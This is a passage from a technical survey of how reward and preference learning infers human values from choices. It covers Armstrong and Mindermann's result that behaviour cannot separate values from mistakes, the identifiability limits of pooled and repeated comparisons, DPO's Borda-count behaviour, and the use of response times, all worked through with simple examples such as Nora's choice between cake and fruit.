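where β sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original language model in the place of the prior. If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The original model therefore affects the outcome both directly and through the reward model.

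A system can rely on some parts of such a prior more than others. Language models seem to capture a good deal about which judgments go with which values, since Sorensen and colleagues obtained predictive profiles from a model they had prompted but not trained for the task. The default weight a model gives each value is less trustworthy. Llama and Gemma weight values differently, so they cannot both match the average weighting in the same population, and their developers probably did not choose the difference. A system could use a language model to propose values and the cases they apply to, but it should estimate the group norm from people.

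### Designed and learned priors compared

A designed hierarchy needs less data because its designers have already done part of the learning. The Moral Machine model worked with samples of no more than 128 people, but its designers had already chosen its 18 features. A low-rank reward model with 4,096 features and eight basis functions must learn almost 33,000 shared parameters before it can use a new person's eight weights. When Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on Community Alignment, it largely memorised the data, correctly predicting 99.5% of the comparisons it had trained on but only 61% of new ones.

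The designed models are also easier to interpret. In the Kleiman-Weiner model, a weight on kin has a clear meaning, whether or not real people have such a weight. Basis functions have no fixed meaning when weights can be negative. For example, one could replace functions for "brief" and "polite" with "brief plus polite" and "brief minus polite", and with suitable weights every prediction would be the same. Eldagla and colleagues tried to describe what their population term rewarded by comparing it with concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they defined using examples written by a language model. For repetition, examples from two language models pointed in roughly opposite directions, although both sets looked correct.

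Learned features cover a wider range of unfamiliar situations than designed structures do. A reward model can score any written answer, while the Moral Machine model cannot represent a question about lying. A designed structure does better when the new case fits within it, such as a newborn relative in the Kleiman-Weiner model. Both approaches work less well for people unlike those they were designed or trained for, as Sun and colleagues and Wiedeman and colleagues found in simulations.

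The amount of new data needed to correct a learned prior depends on where the error lies. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes keeping a system up to date as society changes by asking new participants a small selection of the original questions, then refitting only the participants' weights. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights. But if the basis functions and questions date from a time when hardly anyone thought about animal welfare, there may be no weights that can express a later generation's concern for it. The developers would then have to collect new data on a larger scale to learn new basis functions. In a designed hierarchy, they could add animal welfare as another principle, if somebody noticed that it was missing.

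## Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

The methods described so far all make assumptions about how values lead to choices. Most use the softmax rule with a positive β, under which people tend to choose what they value more. If Nora chooses cake over fruit every day after lunch, the rule implies that she prefers cake. But perhaps she wishes she ate fruit, and gives in whenever cake is in front of her. To distinguish these cases, an observer would have to use the same choices to infer both her reward function and her planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour.

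In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an agent's behaviour alone cannot determine both its values and its mistakes. Hierarchical models gain much of their power by combining evidence from many people, so this result raises the question of whether evidence about a whole population could separate the two.

### One behaviour, many explanations

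Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, a description of what someone would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit a person if together they produce that person's policy. The observer in their proof already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because each one fits when paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the observed policy. The table shows this kind of pair and two others that fit Nora's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three degenerate.

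| Planner | Reward function | What an AI system would do to serve that reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and always produces Nora's actual behaviour | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular, since every outcome is equally good |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
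| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Steer her away from everything she does |

All three pairs predict that Nora will choose cake, but each implies a different way to help her. Under the pair in the second row, she never makes a mistake, even if an advertiser manipulated her into buying the cake. Economics has a close equivalent. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits observed choices perfectly.

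A fourth kind of pair is harder to dismiss as a trick, because it has as much structure as a sensible explanation. Suppose Nora actually gives cake 1 point for its taste and −3 for its effect on her health, and gives fruit 0. Cake is worth −2 to her overall, so she would be better off with fruit. But when cake is within reach, her planner multiplies the taste score by four. Cake then scores 4 − 3 = 1, so she takes it.

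If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else, the new planner and rewards together produce the same behaviour in every situation. Under the new rewards, though, Nora dislikes the taste of cake, wants to damage her health, and is better off by 2 points whenever she eats cake. In symbols, if a planner p and a reward function R fit someone, then so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative.

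A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Suppose an AI system must bring Nora either cake or fruit, and the right choice is worth 1 point more to her than the wrong one. If the system cannot tell which is right, either choice could leave her 1 point worse off. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to half a point whichever is right, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which is that whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

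### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this does not work here. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program for Nora's behaviour is a million bits long. A pair that fits her cannot be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces that behaviour. Each of the three pairs in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible pair is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Under a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, a sensible pair 100 bits longer than a degenerate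 one would be about 10³⁰ times less probable.

The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by describing how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include many such details. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer objected that a draft of the paper had not justified the conjecture, but later found the explanation in their reply convincing. The reviewer also thought the simpler result, that behaviour fits any reward function, added little to 2017 work by Tom Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals.

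The argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so neither version can be much longer than the other. A difference of ten bits would still favour one of them by about 1,000 to 1, but the programming language would determine which one, not anything about Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity, including some that count a program's running time, and concluded that these do not solve the problem either.

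Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people, and noted that existing methods often perform well enough without recovering the true reward. That is a fair point about practice, since every working method assumes something about the planner. But the result shows that we cannot infer this assumption from the behaviour itself, so a good fit to the behaviour does not show that the assumption is right.

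### Milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers already knew of other reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward function. These reasons are easier to deal with, because they remain even when the observer knows the planner.

A person's choices do not determine the scale of their utilities. Someone choosing between fruit and cake would choose the same way if 100 points were added to both utilities. Under the softmax rule, doubling both utilities makes choices more consistent, but halving the consistency parameter β cancels this out, so choices alone cannot reveal the doubling either. The unknown scale matters when a system has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

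Another ambiguity, called reward shaping, concerns when the reward arrives. Suppose Nora takes a bus to a café and eats cake there. One reward function gives her 5 points for eating the cake and nothing for taking the bus. Another gives her 5 points for taking the bus, nothing for eating the cake, and −5 for leaving the café without eating. Both give her a total of 5 if she goes and eats, and 0 if she stays at home or leaves without eating, so they predict the same behaviour.

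The two functions predict different behaviour only if circumstances change. If the bus company reroutes the bus so that it no longer passes the café, the first function predicts that Nora will lose interest in the bus, while the second predicts that she will keep taking it. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to identify the rewards. One is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which determines the rewards up to a constant. The other is to know the reward for one action in each situation, how the environment works, and how heavily the person discounts the future.

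Without such evidence, a system can still allow for the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst-case loss over that set is smallest. The paper also calculates how large that loss could be, which the system can use to decide whether it needs more data. This works well when the remaining reward functions mostly favour the same actions. If the set contains both a reward function and its negative, the system can do no better for Nora than toss the coin.

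New environments do not help with reversed signs either, because the reversed pair produces the same behaviour as the original in every environment, including those where the bus takes a different route. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even when an agent is known to plan perfectly, its behaviour only partly determines its beliefs and its choices in new environments.

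### What more data and more people can settle

Bayes' rule shows why data cannot separate two pairs that predict the same behaviour. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is

P(pair 1 | d) / P(pair 2 | d) = [P(d | pair 1) / P(d | pair 2)] × [P(pair 1) / P(pair 2)]

If the data are equally probable under both pairs, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors.

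Suppose an observer starts with three explanations of Nora's lunches. She loves cake and chooses sensibly (prior probability 0.6), she would rather eat fruit but gives in to temptation (0.3), or she picks at random (0.1). The first two both predict cake with probability 0.9 on any day, and the third predicts it with probability 0.5. After ten cakes in a row, the probability that she picks at random falls to 0.0003, while the other two rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. Love of cake is still twice as probable as temptation, and more cake lunches would not change that ratio, because both explanations predict them equally well.

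A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, and a physicist can ignore the difference because only the predictions matter in physics. The difference does matter to a system that acts on someone's values, because two explanations with identical predictions can call for opposite actions. A comment under the essay gives the example of heroin. Most people avoid it, which could be because they don't want it, or because they do want it and are making a mistake, since people who try it often want more.

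A hierarchical model adds evidence from other people, which is how the learner in the marble example found out what a new bag was likely to contain. To see whether this helps, suppose each person in a population has a number u for how much more they value cake than fruit:

u for each person ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

P(person chooses cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × u))

Here μ is the group norm and σ is how much people vary around it. The choice probability depends only on the product βu. Someone with u = 2 in a population with β = 1 chooses cake with probability 0.88. So does someone with u = −2 in a population with β = −1, where people tend to choose what they value less.

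Reversing the signs of β, μ and every person's u leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The two versions of the population therefore fit equally well, however many people the data include. The blessing of abstraction cannot help, because it works by adding up small pieces of evidence about the upper level, and here each person's choices provide no evidence about which version is correct.

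A hierarchical model can still estimate how strong the group norm is, how much people vary, and which values go together, because reversing every value leaves the spread and the correlations unchanged. It could even recover Schwartz's circle of values, with power opposite universalism, but it could not determine whether people pursue these values or avoid them.

The hierarchy also reduces the number of likely explanations. A model that treated 100 people separately could reverse the signs for each of them independently, giving 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. But suppose the norm is μ = 2 with σ = 0.5. Reversing a typical person's signs would give that person a u of −2, eight standard deviations from the norm, which is extremely improbable under the hierarchical model. The only likely explanations left are that people generally pursue what they value or that they generally pursue the opposite. Any evidence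 about the signs for some people will therefore settle the matter for nearly everyone.

### Where the missing information can come from

An assumption about planners can break the tie. Most hierarchical models make one implicitly by requiring β to be positive. The Kleiman-Weiner model also requires every weight to be positive, so nobody in it can value harm to their family for its own sake. These assumptions are reasonable, but behaviour cannot confirm them. An observer who starts 99% sure that β is positive will still be 99% sure after seeing any number of choices between cake and fruit.

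The other way is to find cases where the observer already knows the reward. Suppose everyone in the population values $20 at 2 points more than $10. A person takes the $20 with probability 0.88 if β is 1 and 0.12 if β is −1. One person taking the $20 multiplies the odds that β is positive by 7.4, and three people doing so multiply them by about 400. If β is the same for money and food, the observer can then conclude that people who keep choosing cake value it more than fruit.

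A hierarchy is most useful here, because it can apply what it has learned from a few people and tasks to many others. But the conclusion about food depends on people choosing food the way they choose money, and plenty of people handle money carefully and eat things they later regret. A hierarchical model could allow β to vary between areas of life and learn by how much, as the marble model learned how much bags vary. It would need known rewards in at least two areas to do this, and it would still have to assume that food resembles them.

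Known rewards are easiest to find in games. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game and gets nothing for losing it. By fixing the reward and restricting the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Researchers can't fix the reward in the same way for a decision about whether to have children.

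### Learning rewards and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) takes the first route and gives its model a short list of planners. People in the model can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. If both payments are a month later, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 once it is available. A "naive" planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and tries to avoid temptation.

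The model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and type of planner together. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model with discounting gives a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café, because the pattern fits someone who sets out for the café but gives in when the route passes close to the doughnut shop. This probability rises if the prior gives less weight to very erratic choosers.

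Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour. Participants had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café, and they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. The model and the participants reached similar conclusions, but neither could have done so from behaviour alone, because the model's designers chose which planners it could consider and included none that seeks out what it dislikes.

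A fixed list of biases will miss any that its designers did not think of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who treats mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

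The researchers simulated 12 kinds of agent moving through small mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. They assumed that each kind of agent plans the same way in similar mazes. This does not rule out an agent that always seeks the lowest reward, so each of their two methods added a further assumption. In the first, the network learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards. The second used no known rewards. Its network began by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the available reward a system would earn by acting on the rewards each method inferred, averaged over all 12 kinds of agent.

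| Method | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that agents follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theoretical problem occurring in practice. Without the optimal start, the network predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes better than any other method, getting 72% right compared with 64% for the version with the start. Yet it recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The published figure is identical for every kind of agent, which may be a reporting error. But a variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards also failed without the optimal start. It predicted moves about as well as before,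 while its share of the reward fell from 85.0% to −3.9%. Someone who judged these methods only by how well they predict behaviour would have chosen one that was worse at recovering the reward.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the network was only an approximate planner. An exact planner that wrongly assumed the agents planned perfectly earned 96% or more of the reward with most of the noise-free biased agents, but 9% with an agent whose only fault was noise.

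Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without the planner. They train a network on many tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the mazes from 2019, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of agent. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

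In other demonstrations, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method could still infer near-optimal behaviour from these errors, because it had learned from the training tasks how to correct them. When the rewards are known, it is therefore possible to identify even a planner that does the opposite of what one would expect.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new people and tasks come from the same distribution as those in training. The method converges on the average reward of everyone who behaves in the same way. Suppose 70% of the people in the training data who ate cake every day were glad to (a reward of 1) and 30% wished they didn't (−1). The method would infer a reward of 0.4 for all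 of them, and a system using that estimate would keep serving cake to the unhappy 30%.

The method also needs a lot of labels. Given difficult demonstrations of picking up and placing an object, the robot covered 78% of the distance when training included 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 situations each. The simulator supplied those labels automatically, but for human values, somebody would have to decide what the true rewards were.

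People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is improving. An observer who assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero can learn at most which option is best. For example, someone who orders the same dish every night may love it, or may like everything on the menu equally.

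An observer can learn more by assuming that the person follows the softmax rule and gradually learns to estimate accurately what they will enjoy. Suppose someone eventually spends 60% of film nights on thrillers, 30% on comedies and 10% on dramas. With β = 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 points more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than dramas. With β = 2, the gaps are half as large. With β = −1, dramas would be the favourite, but the researchers exclude this case by assumption. Watching someone learn therefore gives no independent check on the direction of their preferences, because the observer has assumed that learning leads towards what the person values.

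### People's agreement about one another's mistakes

People constantly judge that someone is making a mistake, and they often agree with each other. Most observers would say that the student with the late paper misjudged the work. Yet the proof applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. The two call these normative assumptions.

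One response is to fill in what behaviour leaves out with assumptions that people share. The studies of inverse planning found that even infants expect others to act efficiently, so some of these assumptions appear early and may be nearly universal. A system could learn them from people's judgments about which choices were mistakes, much as Evans and colleagues used human judgments as the standard for their model. It would then at least interpret people roughly as they interpret one another, and would not conclude that Nora wants to be ill.

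But agreement could reflect a mistaken convention. A woman's neighbours may all think she is making a mistake by giving up a well-paid job to paint, when painting is what she values most. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People from the same culture also disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known puzzles, and can change their minds after hearing an argument. A system that learned its assumptions from one group could mistake that group's customs for facts about everyone else's planners.

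The case for using shared judgments is strongest for assumptions that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people usually try to avoid pain. It is much weaker for judgments about careers, religion or diet, where the judges may be projecting their own values. A hierarchical model could help by estimating how much judges disagree about each kind of choice and treating an assumption as less certain where they disagree more, but it could not detect an error that all the judges share.

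Asking the person directly does not avoid the problem, although it is often sensible. When Nora says that she regrets the cake, her statement is also behaviour, and an observer needs an assumption about her planner to interpret it. People's accounts of their own values also shift with minor details such as the order of the questions. If the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say, her regret is good evidence for the temptation explanation. That assumption seems safer than assuming that people always eat what they value most.

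Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, in which case she calls because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she calls because he looks confident and she expects to lose. The decision is the same, but a programmer who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were good or bad. Even then, the programmer would have to know which part of the procedure represented her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

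## What comparisons from many people leave undetermined

Even with the right choice rule, comparisons can leave parts of the upper level of a hierarchical model undetermined, no matter how many people take part. These can include how much people differ and which values tend to occur together.

Suppose 10,000 people each answer one question anonymously: should a charity spend a $100 donation on school books (A) or on an animal shelter (B)? 60% choose A. Everyone might be torn, with each person choosing A 60% of the time. Or 60% of people might always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. Both populations would produce the same result, so asking more people would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

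Asking the same people again would show whether they are torn or settled. Torn people would give the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while settled people always would. Answers from two different people match 52% of the time in both populations, so we can tell the populations apart only by comparing answers from the same person.

The marble model had the same problem when only one marble was drawn from each of 64 bags. If the average share for A is 0.6 and a woman has chosen A once, that model's formula gives a probability of 0.96 that she will choose A again when α is 0.1, and 0.64 when α is 10. One answer from each person can't determine α, so the weight that partial pooling gives to her own answer comes entirely from the designer's assumption.

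### Why the average preference is uncertain too

The share of people choosing A doesn't determine which option people value more on average. With β = 1, 60% of people choose A if everyone values it 0.41 points above B. The share is also 60% if 70% of people value A 1.8 points above B and the other 30% value B 6 points above A. In the second case, people value B 0.54 points above A on average, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

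*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If a population contains at least two types of people with their own reward functions, no method can learn from anonymous choices which option has the higher average reward. The usual methods, which minimise error summed over data points, also cannot reliably estimate the variance between people. The proofs assume that choice probabilities depend smoothly on differences in reward and put no limits on what each type's rewards might be.

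In practice, a system trained on pooled choices does not learn people's average reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, it ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the other lengths, so DPO ranks them first.

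The result also depends on which alternatives the developers included. Shirali and colleagues used rewards estimated from 19 Pew surveys and found that changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

Their remedy requires very little extra information: each comparison must come with another from the same person. The variance in reward between people is then roughly

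[P(the same person chooses A both times) − P(A)²] / slope²

where the slope is how steeply the choice probability rises with the difference in reward. For the torn population the top line is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and for the settled one it is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24.

The formula treats the softmax curve as a straight line, so it is most accurate when people differ only a little. For the divided population above, it gives a variance of 2.8, but the true variance is 12.8. This underestimate may explain why a stronger correction than the theoretical one worked better when the researchers used the estimate to correct DPO in simulations.

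If people of every type label every comparison, a method that trains the language model directly on those labels can find the best policy for the average reward. But with more than three types, it must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

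### Repeated answers and the option to abstain

Some people who choose between books and a shelter may have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds this possibility and shows which explanations each kind of data can distinguish. In its model, people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option when they have to choose. The table shows four populations in which 60% choose A.

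| Population | Same person answers the same way twice | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time | 52% | 0% |
| 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone has no preference 80% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 52% | 80% |
| 20% of people always prefer A and 80% never have a preference | 60% | 80% |

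An observer who has only repeated answers cannot distinguish the first row from the third, and one who has only abstentions cannot distinguish the first from the second. With both, an observer can distinguish all four rows. In general, anonymous forced choices determine only the balance between A and B. Repeated answers also reveal the amount of stable disagreement, and abstentions reveal the share of answers with no preference behind them.

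The researchers measure stable disagreement by the variance between people in their average answer, scoring A as +1 and B as −1. This variance equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. It is 2 × (0.48 − 0), or 0.96, in the settled population and zero in the torn population.

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. If half of the torn population repeated their first answers, people would agree with themselves 76% of the time, and the estimate of stable disagreement would be 0.48 instead of zero. Asking again after a delay, with the question hidden among others, should reduce this error.

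Estimating how often people agree with themselves takes a manageable number of repeats. If 500 people answer twice, the estimate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues also give a much more cautious guarantee for deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. For one question, 95% confidence requires about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers if the true values are at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds. Their experiments used only simulated data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how consistent real people are.

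Stable disagreement can also come from different beliefs rather than different values. Two people may consistently give different answers because one thinks the shelter is badly run. Asking them the same question again would not reveal this, but asking what they think of the shelter might.

People find some choices too hard to make decisively. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examined interviews in which 20 people each decided three times which of two patients should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult. The researchers distinguish indifference, where nothing important is at stake, from conflict, where strong considerations favour both sides. A single abstain button would record both the same way, although a system should treat them very differently.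 In simulations, letting people report indecision, even without saying which kind, considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

### How many answers each person must give

Two answers per person reveal how much people differ, but not how those differences are distributed. Suppose half of one population chooses A 75% of the time and the other half chooses it 25% of the time. In a second population, an eighth of people always choose A, an eighth always choose B, and the rest choose at random. In both populations, half of all answers favour A, 62.5% of people give the same answer twice when asked twice, and 43.8% give the same answer every time when asked three times. The results first differ with four answers each, when 32% of people in the first population and 34% in the second give the same answer every time.

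Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove the general result in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If each person has a fixed probability of choosing A and gives t independent answers, the data determine only the first t moments of the distribution of those probabilities (the average probability, the average of its square, and so on). However many people take part, the error in the estimated distribution can be as large as about 1 / (4t), or 0.05 with five answers each. This error is the average distance by which people's probabilities would have to move to correct the estimate.

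Pooling still helps a good deal within this limit. With the best methods, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with only 1/√t if the observer uses each person's own share of A answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood reaches the 1/t rate when there are many people and few answers from each.

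Most hierarchical models assume a bell curve where the comparisons leave the shape of the distribution undetermined. With two or three answers per person, a bell curve could fit both of the populations above equally well, so the model would represent the committed minorities as people with mild leanings. Partial pooling would then pull the estimates for committed people too far towards the average.

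Asking each person the same question repeatedly also doesn't show which values go together. Suppose half of a population ranks books first, the shelter second and a museum last, and the other half has the reverse order. In a second population, half rank the shelter first, books second and the museum last, and the other half has the reverse order. In both populations, every pairwise vote is a tie and each person always answers consistently, so repeating one comparison gives the same results in both. But everyone ranks the shelter in the middle in the first population and books in the middle in the second. An observer can tell the populations apart by having each person rank all three options or compare several different pairs.

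In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study the same problem in training language models. They find that comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify the hidden differences between people, but that richer responses, such as rankings of three answers, can be.

### What economists learn from varying the options

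Economists have long used a close relative of these hierarchical models, the random coefficients or "mixed" logit. Each person puts their own weights on the options' measurable characteristics and chooses by the softmax rule. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that such choices can determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, without any assumption about its shape. The characteristics need to vary only over a small range.

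This is consistent with the result of Shirali and colleagues because the economists' model makes an additional assumption, that a person's weights stay the same while the characteristics change. Changing the size of a difference therefore provides new evidence about the same weights. Suppose the utilities in the charity example shrink in proportion to the donation. With $10 instead of $100, 51.0% of people choose A if everyone slightly prefers it, but 48.8% do in the divided population. The softmax curve is nearly straight for such small differences, so the vote follows the average utility, which favours B in the divided population.

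The proof assumes unlimited data, and the differences can be small. If the minority valued B by 4 points instead of 6, the average would favour A by 0.06, and 50.2% of people would choose A with the $10 donation. Distinguishing 50.2% from 48.8% by two standard errors takes about 5,000 answers.

Some features of the distribution are even harder to estimate, such as the fraction of people who put almost no weight on animals. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, shows that in the mixed logit, the share of people whose weight lies below a given level is at best "irregularly" identified. Quadrupling the data normally halves the error of an estimate, but no well-behaved estimator of this share improves that quickly, and results are likely to be unstable.

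The mixed logit also needs a known form of noise. If some people choose more consistently than others, the model cannot separate the size of a person's weights from their consistency, β. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets consistency vary with raters' characteristics and take negative values. It can separate consistency from reward only because it fixes part of the formula for consistency in advance.

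For values, this approach suits questions whose stakes can vary smoothly, such as how much money someone would give up for a friend. It is harder to apply to a promise, which a person either keeps or breaks.

### What response times add

Response times offer another way to estimate a population's average preference from single anonymous answers. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use them for this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Sun and colleagues instead used them to predict one new person's choices.

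Both studies assume that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. In the drift-diffusion version of this model, the evidence moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, with random noise. Without the response times, the model reduces to the softmax rule.

The table shows the model applied to three versions of the charity example. It gives average times as a percentage of the time taken by someone with no preference.

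| Utility of A minus B | Average | Choose A | Time of those choosing A | Time of those choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 for everyone | 0.41 | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.8 for 70% of people, −6 for 30% | −0.54 | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| 1.8 for 70% of people, −4 for 30% | 0.06 | 61% | 79% | 56% |

The three populations make nearly the same choices but differ in how long they take to decide. In the second and third rows, people who choose the shelter decide much faster than those who choose books, which shows that many of the shelter's supporters feel strongly.

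Echenique and colleagues estimate a person's utility difference from each response by multiplying the choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a number that depends on the time taken. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many people approaches the true average preference. They also estimate the threshold, mainly from the fastest responses.

Inferring the strength of preferences from response times depends on everyone having the same threshold. Someone with half the usual threshold and no preference would answer in a quarter of the usual time, and we would mistake the fast answer for a sign of a strong preference. The shared threshold also lets us compare the strength of different people's preferences, which we cannot do from choices alone.

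The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one a day to a year later. They fitted weights on money and delay to each person's choices, about 140 per person, and used the average as the standard. They then estimated the weights from anonymous samples of the choices and compared their direction with the standard. With 5,000 choices, the new method was off by about 4 degrees and an ordinary pooled model by 6 or 7. The improvement is real but small, because the pooled model was already close. The test choices also had only two features, which makes them far simpler than most choices that involve values. To use the method, developers would have to start recording response times, which standard datasets for training language models leave out.

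### Priorities that span many decisions

Some values concern the pattern across many decisions rather than any single decision. Flanigan and Si show that an observer who relies on comparisons about single decisions can miss such values completely, even after asking every possible question many times and knowing who gave each answer.

In a version of their example, a charity has two equal grants and two applicants, one of them Ann's nephew. Ann puts a weight of 0.9 on equality, meaning that each applicant should get one grant, and 0.1 on helping family. An interviewer asks her who should get the first grant. Equality would mean giving it to whichever applicant won't get the second, but Ann doesn't know who that is. If she thinks both applicants are equally likely to get the second grant, her concern for equality gives her no reason to prefer either one, so she chooses her nephew because he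 is family. When the interviewer asks about the second grant, she chooses him again for the same reason.

A system that learned from Ann's answers would give both grants to her nephew. By her weights, that scores 0.1, while one grant each scores 0.95. The researchers prove that in such cases the weight on equality could be any number that is at least zero and less than one. Ann's answers would be less consistent than those of someone who cared only about family, but an observer who doesn't know her β could not tell why.

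If each person's answers contain no information about how much weight they place on equality, a hierarchical model cannot learn the group norm for that weight either, no matter how many people are added. Its estimate of the norm would simply be the prior its designers chose.

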